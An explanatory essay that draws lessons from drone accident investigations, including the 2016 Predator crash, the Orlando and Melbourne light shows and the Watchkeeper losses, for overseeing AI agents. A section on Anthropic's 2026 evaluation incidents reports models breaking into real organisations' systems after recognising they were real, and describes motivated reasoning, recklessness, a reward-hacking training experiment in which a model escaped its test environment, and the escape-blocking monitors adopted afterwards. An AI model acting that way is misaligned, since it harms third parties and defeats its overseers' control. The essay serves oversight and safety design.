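# What Drone Accident Investigations Teach About Overseeing AI Agents

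## How drones are controlled, and what AI agents have in common with them

A drone, or unmanned aircraft, has no pilot on board. A person on the ground flies it remotely, its own software flies it, or the two share the work. Armed forces, police, surveyors and delivery companies use drones, and for decades some have lost contact with their operators, flown off or surprised the people in charge of them. Public bodies have investigated many of these accidents and published their findings.

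An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly calling software tools, with limited human involvement. It may edit code, send messages or change records on computers far from whoever gave it the job. Like drone crews, the people who run agents are responsible for a system that acts out of their reach, and they know what it is doing mostly from the data sent back over a connection.

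### The parts of an unmanned aircraft system

Regulators call a drone and the equipment that controls it an "unmanned aircraft system". The control station on the ground can be a handheld controller with two sticks or a cabin with consoles for a pilot and a camera operator. A radio or satellite control link connects the station to the aircraft, where software turns commands into movements of the rotors or control surfaces.

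The link carries data both ways. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, uses "uplink" for the part that sends commands to the aircraft and "downlink" for the part that sends the aircraft's status to the pilot. US Air Force investigators call them the command link and the return link. They can fail separately, so a pilot can stop receiving any information from an aircraft that still responds to commands.

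How much the software does varies widely. A pilot may steer directly with the sticks, or enter a waypoint (a point on the map) and let the flight computer work out how to get there. The second method counts as "indirect control" under the FAA definitions in the National Academies' *Glossary of Terms*. Even a flight programmed from take-off to landing needs a link to the pilot, in the FAA's view, because the pilot must be able to take over to avoid a collision or give way.

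The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Unmanned Aircraft System Operations in UK Airspace* (2024) divides drone automation into six levels. At Level 0 the pilot does everything. At Level 1 software assists the pilot with a function. At Level 2 the software takes over that function, and the pilot and software share control and monitoring. At Level 3 the software also monitors the surroundings and responds to them, while a human supervises and intervenes when necessary. At Level 4 the software operates without supervision, and at Level 5 people only set high-level goals and cannot intervene.

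At Level 4, the pilot learns only whether the operation is meeting its objectives and receives no flight information. Yet the authority lists a "fall back ready human" for when the system exceeds its safety limits. That person would have to take over a flight already in trouble without having seen any flight information beforehand.

The software's authority can also change in mid-flight. When no other aircraft are nearby, the pilot may decide every change of plan, but when one is close, the signal delay may leave no time to get the pilot's approval. The aviation regulator expects that the software may also need full authority if the link is lost. The software may therefore have the most authority when nobody on the ground can see what it is doing.

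### Lost link, flyaway and mode confusion

*Lost link* is the state in which the control link has failed and the aircraft flies on its own software. For example, a survey drone might lose radio contact behind a hill, then climb and return to its launch point. It would be following a lost-link procedure that someone programmed before the flight, such as holding, returning, landing or ending the flight. The FAA's definition includes a "predictable or planned maneuver", so a lost link need not be an accident. In February 2025, a control station at Lydd, in Kent, lost power after someone unplugged a laptop, which isolated the backup supply. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found that the aircraft flew a holding pattern until its crew restored contact and brought it back.

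A *flyaway* is a flight that leaves its intended path or area and does not respond to its operator. For example, the same survey drone might head out over a lake instead of coming home, and no command would change its course. Under the FAA's definitions, this differs from an ordinary lost link because either nobody set up a lost-link procedure or the aircraft is not carrying it out. On Salisbury Plain in December 2025, a navigation module fault took a test aircraft out of its geofence, the automatic limit on the airspace it may enter. A geofence is only as reliable as the aircraft's estimate of its own position. The AAIB found that the test team had lost command and control, and that they ended the flight once they had confirmed the aircraft was over a safe area.

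A *mode* is a software setting that determines how the system responds to a given input or event. *Mode confusion* occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the system is in or what that mode does. For example, an operator lets go of the sticks expecting the drone to hover, but it is in a manual mode and the wind carries it away.

Any of these failures can lead to another. DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020) describes a British flight in which an error involving GPS and compass, at about 65 feet, put the aircraft into a mode that requires manual flying. The crew kept trying to trigger the automatic return instead. By the time the drone had drifted behind trees and towards houses, they could not see it and did not want to take manual control, so their mistake about the mode had led to something close to a flyaway. In Poole, wind carried a police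 drone out of sight before its link failed. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* reports that one of the drone's two batteries had disconnected shortly after take-off. When the other ran low, the aircraft began an automatic landing and hit the wall of a house.

The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) gives a much fuller account of an accident on 8 March 2016, when a crew in Nevada was flying an MQ-1B Predator, an armed surveillance drone, on a combat support mission. The pilot's console locked up while the pilot was updating an emergency waypoint, and both links dropped at the same time. The crew had a checklist for each problem but none for the two together. They began with the lost-link checklist, but its first step was to disable the command link, which they could not do from the locked console. So they moved control to the neighbouring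 console, as the locked-console checklist directed. Both links came back for five to seven seconds, long enough to show the aircraft flying south on its emergency mission, the Predator's lost-link procedure.

Then a satellite station cut the link. The instructor who had joined the crew asked the station to restore it, but only the command link came back. Without the return link, the crew saw nothing from the aircraft and concluded that it had no link at all and was flying home. It had actually turned back to the north-west, on the heading they had set earlier, and was responding to the new console. The throttle lever on that console had been the camera operator's zoom control until the switch, and it was at idle. With the engine idling, the software could maintain airspeed only by making the aircraft descend. The aircraft hit the ground about fifteen minutes after the switch. The crash cost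 $4,216,800 and injured no one.

A lost link had led to mode confusion, and the aircraft followed its console settings all the way to the ground, so this was not a flyaway.

### Who investigates, and what a "cause" is

Three civil bodies supply much of the public record on drone accidents: the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in the United States, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) in the United Kingdom and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB). They do not investigate every crash. Under the NTSB's *Amendment to the Definition of Unmanned Aircraft Accident* (2022), a drone crash counts as an accident if someone dies or is seriously injured, or if the drone has an airworthiness certificate and is substantially damaged. The certificate requirement replaced a weight threshold of 300 pounds. Most small commercial drones have no certificate, so the record includes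 few crashes of the most common drones.

NTSB investigators gather facts, analyse them and draft a report, and the agency's five members then vote on the *probable cause*, which is their judgement of which events and conditions most likely produced the accident (NTSB, 2024). It is not a legal verdict. Under *49 C.F.R. § 831.4*, the NTSB does not investigate to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame, and the AAIB (2021) calls it inappropriate to use its reports for that purpose. Investigators have practical reasons not to assign blame. Witnesses talk more freely when an investigator is not building a case against them, and a finding that the pilot was careless does not show the next crew what to change.

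Military investigations differ in purpose. The UK Ministry of Defence convenes service inquiries to establish what happened and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. The stated purpose of the American board that examined the Predator crash included preserving evidence for litigation, claims and disciplinary action. Its president determined the cause on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and federal law bars the use of that opinion as evidence in civil or criminal proceedings. Such reports still explain in detail how an accident happened, but "prevention, not blame" is not an accurate description of their purpose.

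The way investigators word a cause affects the lesson readers take from it. Air Combat Command's press summary, *MQ-1B Accident Investigation Released*, attributed the crash to a lost datalink and the crew's "misperception" of the control settings. The board president also cited the idle throttle, but first cited the aircraft's failure to give the crew a "reasonably discernable indication" that the command link was still working. Someone who read only the summary might retrain crews, although the full finding points to a problem with the display.

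### What an AI agent consists of

An AI agent is built around a language model, which takes in text and produces text. The model can't act by itself, so a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The program sends the model its instructions and a record of the work so far. The model replies with either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to use a tool, for example to run a command or send an email. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back. A long job can take hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, the program reaches a limit on time or cost, or a person steps in.

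The tools usually need credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, to open other systems. People follow the work through an oversight channel, which lets them see what the agent does and approve, correct or stop it. For example, a company might give an agent a queue of refund requests. The agent reads a request, looks up the order, pays the customer and moves to the next one. It has a key to the payment system, and the manager oversees it through a list of completed refunds and a stop button.

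The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CAP 722D Glossary of terms* (2024) defines terms that are useful for describing how much such an agent may do alone. A "highly automated" system still needs a human input, such as confirmation of a proposed action, while a "high authority" system evaluates data, selects an action and carries it out without human input. The refund agent could be either, depending on whether the manager approves each payment. It would not be "autonomous" in the glossary's sense, because that term covers only operations in which the pilot cannot intervene.

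### Matching the parts

| Unmanned aircraft | AI agent | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Airframe, motors and sensors | Tools | Good: both act on the world and return readings |
| Onboard flight software | Surrounding program and model | Good for the program, poor for the model |
| Ground control station | Chat window, console or dashboard | Good |
| Command link | Path for instructions, approvals and the stop | Good |
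| Return link | Logs, status messages and the agent's summaries | Partial |
| Waypoint | Written instruction | Partial: coordinates have one meaning, sentences may have several |
| Lost-link procedure | What the program does when nobody answers | Often missing |
| Geofence | Permissions and network restrictions | Good |

On the return link, an agent's summary of its work calls for more caution than a drone's airspeed reading, because it comes from the same model whose conduct the manager is trying to check, not from a sensor. Logs that the surrounding program writes are closer to telemetry.

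Several features of drone flight have no counterpart in AI agents. An agent does not fall when it stops, although it may leave work half done. It has no battery to run out, so it may keep running unless someone sets a limit. Agents also lack the outside observers that aircraft have. At Lydd, air traffic control could see the drone by its transponder throughout the loss of contact, and radar tracked the Predator until it descended below coverage. The closest equivalent for an agent is the records of the systems it acts on, provided someone is reading them.

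Credentials are the part of an agent most foreign to aviation. A drone's encryption keys protect its own link, whereas an agent's keys give it powers inside other people's systems and may stay valid after the job ends. The model has no real equivalent in aviation either. Language models are commonly non-deterministic, meaning they can respond differently to the same input. The UK Civil Aviation Authority notes that no regulation specifically prohibits non-deterministic systems, but that aviation would have to settle a number of safety-assessment issues before accepting them. A model can also reason about the people who supervise it, which no flight computer in these accidents did.

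### When a lesson carries over

Drones and AI agents are alike only in some ways, so not every lesson from a drone accident applies to agents. A lesson applies if the mechanism that caused the accident also exists in the agent's setting and the remedy can address it there.

Propeller icing, in which ice spoils the shape of the blades and reduces thrust, fails the test because agents have no blades. But the test applies to each mechanism, and one accident may involve several. When another Predator crashed with ice on its structure, a U.S. Air Force board found that it had entered cloud just as its satellite link dropped for a moment. Running into trouble during a brief loss of contact may well be relevant to agents, even though the ice is not.

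An operator's display can freeze while the drone still receives commands. The operator may then take the last picture, or the lack of new information, as a guide to what the drone is doing now. A Predator crew made this mistake in 2016. Ten years earlier, a console lock-up began the events that led another crew to crash near Nogales, Arizona. Air Combat Command also reported that a crew with degraded video and telemetry kept entering commands until the aircraft went out of control.

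The same thing can happen to the refund manager. The feed that updates the list breaks, the list stops growing, and the manager assumes the agent has paused. Before restarting it, the manager raises the maximum refund. But the agent is still running on a server, and it applies the new maximum to its next payment.

One remedy is to show the age of the last report and, separately, whether commands are getting through. Aircraft consoles can already do part of this. When an MQ-9, a larger relative of the Predator, lost its uplink three seconds after touchdown, the crew got a loud beep and a red uplink warning, according to the U.S. Air Force board. For an agent, a timestamp on each report and an acknowledgement of each instruction would be enough, and neither is hard to build.

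Experienced Predator pilots had another remedy, which the 2016 board judged better than the official checklist. When a console locked up, they first cut the command link, which sent the aircraft into its emergency mission. The remedy works because that mission exists. If nobody has written a lost-link procedure for the refund agent, it keeps issuing refunds after the manager cuts the connection.

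## Checking the operating limits before the start, for one machine or many

Before a drone takes off, its operator decides where it may fly and in what conditions. The drone usually works inside an operating area surrounded by a buffer zone, and the public stays beyond the buffer. The drone should stay out of the buffer, which leaves room to stop it if it strays. The main weather limit is the strongest wind in which the drone can hold its position.

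A geofence stores such a line in software as map coordinates, which the aircraft checks against its satellite position. The aircraft's response to crossing the line varies by product. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the light-show drones in a Melbourne accident fly home when they cross the fence and shut off their motors if they remain outside. Some operators use two fences. FLYING's *Questions Remain After July Fourth Drone Show Falls Apart* describes a company that promised in its FAA paperwork to use a two-layer geofence and bring failing drones down in a lake.

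Someone has to measure, type or copy each of these limits. If a figure is wrong, a drone can stay inside its fence for the whole flight and still be too close to the crowd.

### An out-of-date map at Goodwood

In July 2019 an Australian company flew the Airspeeder, a 95 kg scale model of a planned racing aircraft, in front of about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. The aircraft flew out of control and crashed. It had no satellite receiver, so it had no geofence. Its limits were lines on a plan, which the pilot and a spotter had to match to the ground by eye.

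The AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021) describes the plan in the operator's safety case, the document in which an operator argues to the regulator that a flight will be safe. The plan set out a display area of about 90 by 450 metres, then a 45-metre buffer towards the guests, then another 30 metres to their viewing platform. The operator had drawn it on a 2015 Google Earth image, using the eastern edge of the runway as the edge of the display area. In August 2017 the aerodrome had removed 15 metres from that side of the runway, so a pilot who flew to the edge visible on the day would have had 15 metres less width than the safety case specified.

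The official aeronautical listing gave the new runway width, so anyone who looked it up would have found the mistake. The old image did not cause the crash, and the error gave the pilot less space. But if the aerodrome had widened the runway instead, the same method would have given the pilot an extra 15 metres that nobody had assessed.

The size of the buffer was open to question as well. If the crew cut the power, the aircraft would keep moving forward as it fell. Ignoring air resistance, the distance it covers is

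d = v × (t + √(2h/g))

where v is its speed, t the time the crew takes to react, h its height and g the acceleration due to gravity. The regulator's exemption allowed 11 metres per second and the height limit was 20 metres, which gives a fall of about two seconds and a distance of 22 metres. The operator's calculation stopped there, with t at zero. To keep the wreck inside the 45-metre buffer, the AAIB worked out, the spotter had to act within 2.1 seconds. European guidance published later that year assumes a reaction time of 2 seconds, so the buffer was only just wide enough.

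However, it was wide enough only at 11 metres per second. The safety case gave a maximum display speed of 16.7 metres per second, at which the spotter had 0.7 seconds. Both limits applied on the day because the exemption set the lower speed but also told the operator to follow the safety case. The UK Civil Aviation Authority had worked from documents, without meeting the operator or inspecting the aircraft.

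The same calculation works for an agent if we count distance in actions. If an agent pays a refund every two seconds and its manager needs a minute to notice a problem and react, the company needs to be able to afford 30 bad refunds.

### A misplaced show in Orlando

In a drone light show, each aircraft follows its own flight path. The crew enters two settings, the centre of the show and the direction it faces, and the software uses them to position the paths for the whole fleet.

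On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements launched 500 drones from a small peninsula in Lake Eola, in Orlando, Florida. Several collided soon after take-off, and one struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, seriously injuring him. The NTSB's final report, as summarised in WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), found that the show's centre was about 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software assigned drones to the wrong paths, some of which crossed. The heading was also off by about 7 degrees, which brought the show some 18 metres closer to the spectators.

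The effect of a rotation grows with distance from the pivot, so a seven-degree rotation moves a point 150 metres away by about 18 metres.

The geofence did not catch the error because it had shifted along with the flight paths. The NTSB noted in its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* that the misalignment had put the hard fence too close to the audience. A fence positioned from the same entry as the flight paths cannot reveal a mistake in that entry, because a drone on a misplaced path is still inside the misplaced fence. The fence also had the wrong margin. Sky Elements had cut its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days before the show, but nobody had changed the setting on the pilot's laptop.

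A few minutes before the start, about five drones were not accepting their launch data, so the crew rebooted the whole fleet. The status display then showed green for all but two drones, which the crew removed before arming the rest. But the NTSB reported that the file containing the final flight paths had never been sent, so a drone could show green without holding the right file. Investigators also later found that an adjustment to the show's centre had reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

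The NTSB gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the physical launch site. A more useful finding for other operators is that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The company has since told the NTSB that a chief pilot or second-in-command must verify them before each launch. This should help, provided the second person has something independent to check against. Someone who reads the same wrong centre off the same screen will probably approve it, but a separate satellite receiver at the corner of the launch grid would show the error.

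### A wind limit measured on the ground in Melbourne

At Docklands, in Melbourne, on 14 July 2023, the crew had the correct wind limit but measured the wind only at ground level. Damoda, the manufacturer, set the limit at 8 metres per second, or 15.6 knots. Beside the launch grid, the pilot's handheld meter showed 11 to 14 knots, apart from one gust of 29. The forecast for an airport 6 nautical miles away was 18 knots, gusting to 28. When the copilot judged the conditions suitable, the pilot pointed out that they had measured only at ground level. Nobody took a reading higher up, and the pilot launched 500 drones at 18:30.

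The wind exceeded the drones' limit within ten seconds of their sending back the first wind data, and on the way to the show area it reached more than twice the limit. The drones could not hold position. They drifted, collided and crossed the geofence, and 427 of them ended up in the harbour, where divers recovered 236.

The crew could have found out in several ways that the wind was above the limit. The company's wind plan let the pilot send up a single drone to test the conditions, but the plan was attached to the event paperwork and the pilot did not know about this option. The checklist called for a wind reading every five minutes in the last half-hour, but only "if the pilot has capacity", and the last reading came 13 minutes before launch. The control software also displayed a live wind estimate in the corner of the screen, calculated from the drones' tilt and how hard their motors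 were working. Damoda had added this display in a recent version, and neither crew member knew it was there. The display gave no alert when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told the ATSB that they would probably have ended the show if they had seen the estimate.

The width of the exclusion zone, which kept the public away from the show, also depended on the wind limit. The company's table gave a wider zone for a higher show, reaching 70 metres at 400 feet, but it assumed that the wind would stay within the drones' limit. The pilot measured 62 metres from the show area to a public jetty, then set the geofence 8 to 15 metres out from the show area, which left only 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and the jetty. The ATSB calculated that with a tailwind of twice the limit, at the planned height of 126 metres, the zone needed to be more than 100 metres wide, so even a correctly measured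 zone would have been too small. The investigators did not consider the crew's departures from the approved limits a contributing factor.

At a rehearsal the night before, the crew had planned to fly ten drones through part of the programme. The wind was too strong, so they hovered the drones at 10 metres and landed them. They found from this small test that the show's launch location was wrong, and corrected it, but the test gave them no information about the wind at 126 metres.

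### One supervisor, hundreds of machines

One person cannot steer 500 drones at once, so each aircraft at Docklands followed its own timed waypoints. The drones flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other. The pilot could watch the sky and a screen that showed a coloured box for each drone with a fault: red for immediate action, orange for an automatic return, and blue for monitoring.

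That display suits faults that occur one at a time. In May 2024 one drone in a practice swarm of 500 near Goole, in Yorkshire, had a motor failure and fell away from the operators, according to a short record from the AAIB (2024). A fault like that calls for one decision about one drone. Wind and wrong files affect the whole fleet at once, so the number of similar faults is a better clue than the details of any one of them. Suppose that one drone in a fleet of 500 fails per show on average, and that failures are independent. The chance of ten or more failing in the same show is then about one in ten million. The Docklands pilot had never seen more than one autopilot failure at a time and now saw up to ten. A shared cause was much more likely than separate failures, and treating each drone separately could not fix it.

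Fifteen seconds after the first drones left the ground, 45 were showing errors. Half a minute later another 78 were out of position, bringing the total to about a quarter of the fleet. The swarm then set off for the show area, as programmed. The pilot's first command to hold position failed because no aircraft had been selected to receive it. The second got through 37 seconds after the swarm had begun to move, and less than a minute later the control station lost contact with almost 400 drones.

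By then, there was no good way to stop all the drones. Ordering the whole swarm home would probably have caused more collisions, and a command to hold position would not have helped the drones that the wind was already pushing out of place. In Orlando, the pilot decided after the collisions that pausing the show and recovering aircraft in mid-air would be more dangerous than letting it finish. The remaining drones landed without further incident.

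Aborting is much easier while the fleet is still above its launch site, provided someone has already decided what would justify it. A pilot who has just seen 123 faults appear in 45 seconds cannot be expected to work out how many faults should trigger an abort. After Docklands, the operator added several go/no-go points to the launch sequence. Such a point is safest if the fleet waits there until someone releases it, rather than continuing until someone stops it, as it did at Docklands.

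The pilot also had too much else to do. The operations manager had left, so the pilot had taken over planning and client contact, and spent part of the last hour sending the client updates. The copilot, who would normally have handled the interruptions, was out of practice. A boat's mast stood in the way of the swarm, so the pilot had to move the show, using a function they had never used before. The colleague who knew how to do it was unreachable for eight minutes. The harbour would be closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the harbour authority had refused to move the slot. The operator now requires two approved pilots at every show and restricts interruptions before launch.

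US rules have mostly been written for one pilot per aircraft, so the Orlando show needed a waiver from Part 107, the FAA's rules for small drones. Before granting one, the agency examines the software, the geofencing, the plans for single and multiple failures and the number of staff, FLYING reported. In August 2025 the FAA proposed separate rules, Part 108, for routine flights beyond the operator's sight. Responsibility would rest mainly with the operating company, which would have an operations supervisor responsible for its flights as a whole and a flight coordinator to watch flights in progress and intervene when necessary. At Docklands one pilot had been doing much of both jobs.

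Dividing the work does not remove the shared cause, though. If a company starts 500 refund agents from one configuration file that gives the maximum refund in cents, and the payment system expects dollars, every agent's limit is a hundred times too high. Each agent's log may look normal. The mistake shows up in the total, so a fleet supervisor needs to see the total as well as the individual faults.

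### Anthropic's open connection

In 2026 a similar set-up error let AI agents into the systems of three organisations unconnected to the test the agents were taking. Anthropic had been measuring the hacking ability of its Claude models with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of information hidden on another machine in a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, supplied the test environment. The models ran without some of the safeguards used in Anthropic's public products, because Anthropic wanted to see what they could do.

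The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but they did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look. Axios corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* on this point to reflect Anthropic's account that the models had not "escaped" from anything.

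Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six, the earliest from April, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six involved the same organisation. When Anthropic published its findings on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the unauthorised access.

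Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so occasional checks of the transcripts are unlikely to find one. Anthropic later said that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the event. Its sampling rate is not public, but a reviewer who picked 1% of the runs at random would have had roughly a 6% chance of including at least one of the six.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs and carried on, in two of them after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, although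 later than Anthropic would have liked. Each model faced a different scenario, so these differences are weak evidence about which model is safer.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, which is a fault in the models' own aims or judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, still attributes the incidents to poor operational security but adds two alignment failures. One is motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing what suits the task. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to finish a narrow exercise. Anthropic called these conclusions preliminary and planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

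The company also suspects that its training contributed. Some training tasks can be passed by cheating, and a model trained on them may learn to pursue a score by any means. To test this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other parties' systems. In the same simulations, several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment makes the explanation plausible but does not establish what caused the six runs.

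The revised account fits the evidence better. The open connection explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why one of them carried on after recognising that they were real. A geofence error doesn't raise that second question, because a drone in the wrong place does not draw conclusions about where it is.

Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no connection except the one to the model. Testers should also confirm that the exercise can be solved, since a model that can't reach its intended target tends to look for another. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, a monitor now blocks attempts to leave the environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

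Of the fixes, changing the wording takes the least effort. Anthropic now wants boundaries written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims that there is no access. A model that has been told it has no access but finds a working connection has to decide whether the connection is real or part of the exercise, while an instruction not to use it applies in either case.

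### What to check before starting an agent

Goodwood's planners could have checked the runway, and the Docklands crew could have sent one drone up to show height. The equivalent for an agent is to test the boundary from inside, using the same account, machine and network that the agent will use. An engineer's laptop may sit behind a different firewall and hold different permissions, so a blocked connection there means little. For the refund agent, a short script that uses the agent's credentials is enough:

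| What the agent's instructions state | Test, with the agent's own credentials | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not pay more than $200 | Request $201 on a dummy order | Payment system refuses |
| Do not use the internet | Request a page from an outside server the company owns | Connection fails |
| Work only on European orders | Open a dummy American order | Access denied |
| Do not change customer records | Edit a dummy customer's address | Access denied |

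Working down the first column also shows whether what the agent is told is true. If the dummy payment of $201 goes through, the limit exists only in the instructions, and the company is relying on the model to obey them. The company may decide to accept that for a small sum, but it should at least know that it is doing so.

A script tests only what its author thought of. For agents that can write and run their own code, Anthropic recommends also asking the model to look for a way out and telling it to stop and report if it finds one. People should watch this test closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sealed environment.

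The tests have to come after the last change. In Orlando the crew rebooted the fleet minutes before the show, and at Docklands the pilot was still moving the flight paths 15 minutes before launch. Giving an agent a new access key or tool, or editing its instructions, is the same kind of change, and whoever makes it should run the tests again.

Then the operator should start one agent on a small but real job and compare the payment system's records with what the agent was supposed to do. A single run will expose a wrong currency or a missing permission. It will almost certainly miss behaviour that appears once in 23,500 runs, so monitoring has to continue afterwards. It also can't reveal problems that arise only when many agents work at once, such as two of them refunding the same order. The next batch might be ten agents and the one after that a hundred, with a person checking the totals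 before releasing each batch.

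## Showing which mode the system is in and limiting overrides

A machine's response to a fault depends on its mode. A drone that detects a fault on its landing approach may climb away and try again, or keep descending if its crew has switched on an override. The British Army lost two Watchkeeper drones, in October 2014 and November 2015, after their crews had selected an override that suppressed every automatic abort at once. In both cases the software registered a landing while the aircraft was still in the air, and the aircraft pitched nose-down into the ground.

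### How Watchkeeper's software registers a landing

Watchkeeper is a surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres and a maximum weight of 500 kg. Its crew send commands from a ground station but cannot move the control surfaces directly. An onboard flight computer works out how to execute the commands, including the entire landing.

The computer has to register touchdown because its next steps are safe only on the ground. It moves the tail surfaces to push the nose down, so that the nosewheel can steer, and it sets the engine to idle. A switch that closes when the wheels take weight can register touchdown, and a Watchkeeper prototype had one. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) reports that Thales UK, the main contractor, removed it because such switches had failed on an earlier drone and because Watchkeeper had to be able to use rough landing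 strips, which were more likely to damage them. The nosewheel still has a switch, but it only keeps the radar and laser from transmitting on the ground.

The flight computer works from height and motion instead. The landing phase begins at the "connect point", roughly 110 metres above the ground, where the computer turns on two laser altimeters. These measure height by bouncing light off whatever is below. The software then goes through four steps:

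1. When the altimeters read less than 1 metre for a tenth of a second, the software opens a time window in which it looks for a touchdown.
2. During the window, it compares the aircraft's vertical acceleration and pitch rate with a threshold. If they exceed it for a tenth of a second, the software records a "ground touch".
3. If the acceleration then looks like a bounce, the software records an "air jump" and waits for the aircraft to settle.
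4. When the aircraft settles, the software records it as on the ground and stops looking for bounces.

The test in step 2 is

a − q > 7

where a is a measure of vertical acceleration in metres per second squared and q is the pitch rate in degrees per second. In steady flight both are about zero. When the main wheels hit the runway, the jolt makes a positive. The nose then drops, which makes q negative, so subtracting it raises the total further.

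However, if the nose drops fast enough, the system can pass the test without a jolt. For example, if the nose is falling at 12 degrees per second and a is −4, the result is 8. The test is therefore reliable only close to the ground, and the height check in step 1 is supposed to keep it from running anywhere else.

A time limit provides some protection if that check fails. The aircraft must be rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the first altimeter reading below 1 metre. Otherwise the computer aborts the landing and the aircraft climbs away.

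### What the overrides suppress

The time limit is one of about 20 conditions that make the computer abort. Others include straying from the approach path, flying too close to the ground too early, losing contact with the ground station and getting conflicting readings from the two altimeters. The crew can also abort by pressing a button.

For many of these conditions, the crew can select a specific override before landing, which suppresses only the check for that condition. Others, including engine failure, a violent bounce and the 2.8-second limit, have no specific override.

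The master override suppresses all the automatic aborts, leaving the crew's button as the only way to abort. With the override on, if the laser altimeters fail or disagree late in the approach, the software also discards both of them and opens the landing window at 20 metres instead of 1 metre. Without the altimeters, the computer has to rely on satellite height, which may be several metres out, so the narrow window might not open in time. But with the wider window, the software could mistake turbulence for a touchdown during another 19 metres of descent.

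The crew's controls and messages made the overrides harder to understand. The names of two specific overrides were swapped, which the inquiry described as a known problem. Selecting "altitude deviation" suppressed the check for flying too close to the ground, and selecting "ground proximity" suppressed the check on height relative to the approach path. A crew that went by the names would turn off a check they wanted to keep, and the aircraft would still abort because of the one they meant to turn off. When a specific override did suppress an abort, the screen still showed "Landing Aborted" while the aircraft continued to land.

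### West Wales, October 2014

Civilian operators were flying the first aircraft, WK031, on a training flight from West Wales Airport. With thunderstorms forecast, they decided to end the flight after 90 minutes. FlightGlobal reported that they doubted the laser altimeters would work properly over a wet runway and expected the aircraft to abort if it found a height discrepancy. So they selected the override for altitude differences, and then the master override.

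The specific override already dealt with disagreement between the altimeters. The master override removed the other protections too, and made the 20-metre window possible. That window opened, and in the turbulence the aircraft moved sharply enough to pass the ground-touch test. It pitched down when it was 10 to 15 feet (about 3 to 4.6 metres) above the ground. With altimeters reading correctly, the normal window would still have been closed at that height.

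The landing system reported to the crew that the aircraft had landed. They learned of the crash from a call on the control tower's frequency, and their command to cut the engine had no effect. This display was working but showed false information, whereas the console in the Nogales case went blank before the crash.

### Boscombe Down, November 2015

An Army crew flew the second aircraft, WK006, from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire to give two newly qualified operators practice. The airfield was in fog. At landing time the cloud base was below 100 feet and visibility was 200 metres. The ground radar that normally guides the landing had stopped working, so the aircraft had to use satellite positioning.

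The crew followed the low-cloud procedure on their reference cards and selected "altitude deviation". Because the names were swapped, this was the right choice for suppressing false ground-proximity warnings. On the first approach, laser light reflected off the cloud just below the aircraft, so the altimeters read 0.53 and 0.85 metres when the aircraft was more than 300 feet up, and the landing window opened. The software detected no touchdown within 2.8 seconds and aborted. On the second approach, the software recorded a ground touch and a bounce, but the time limit again ended the attempt.

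Both aborts were correct. The crew's screen showed the reason as "LAND STATUS TIMEOUT", which was accurate but did not show that the software had been trying to detect a touchdown while the aircraft was still hundreds of feet above the runway. The time limit had no specific override, so the crew could suppress it only with the master override. They discussed this with their authorising officer, who approves a flight and can intervene in it, and selected the master override less than three minutes after the second abort.

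| Time | Height | What happened on the third approach |
|---|---|---|
| 15:49:46.0 | 362 ft | The altimeters read 0.34 and 0.94 metres; the landing window opens |
| 15:49:47.2 | | The nose drops and the software records a ground touch, then a bounce |
| 15:49:48.8 | | The time limit expires; the master override suppresses the abort |
| 15:49:49.5 | 325 ft | The software records the aircraft as on the ground |
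| 15:50:25.5 | 136 ft | The altimeters disagree; the master override suppresses the abort |
| 15:50:46.3 | About 23 ft | The software goes straight to the steps that follow a landing |
| 15:50:48.0 | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway, 35 degrees nose-down |

The aircraft had arrived above its approach path, so the computer lowered the nose to descend to the right height. The software registered this ordinary manoeuvre as a ground touch. The time limit expired 0.7 seconds before the software recorded the aircraft as on the ground, so an abort at that moment would have prevented the crash, as one probably had on the second approach.

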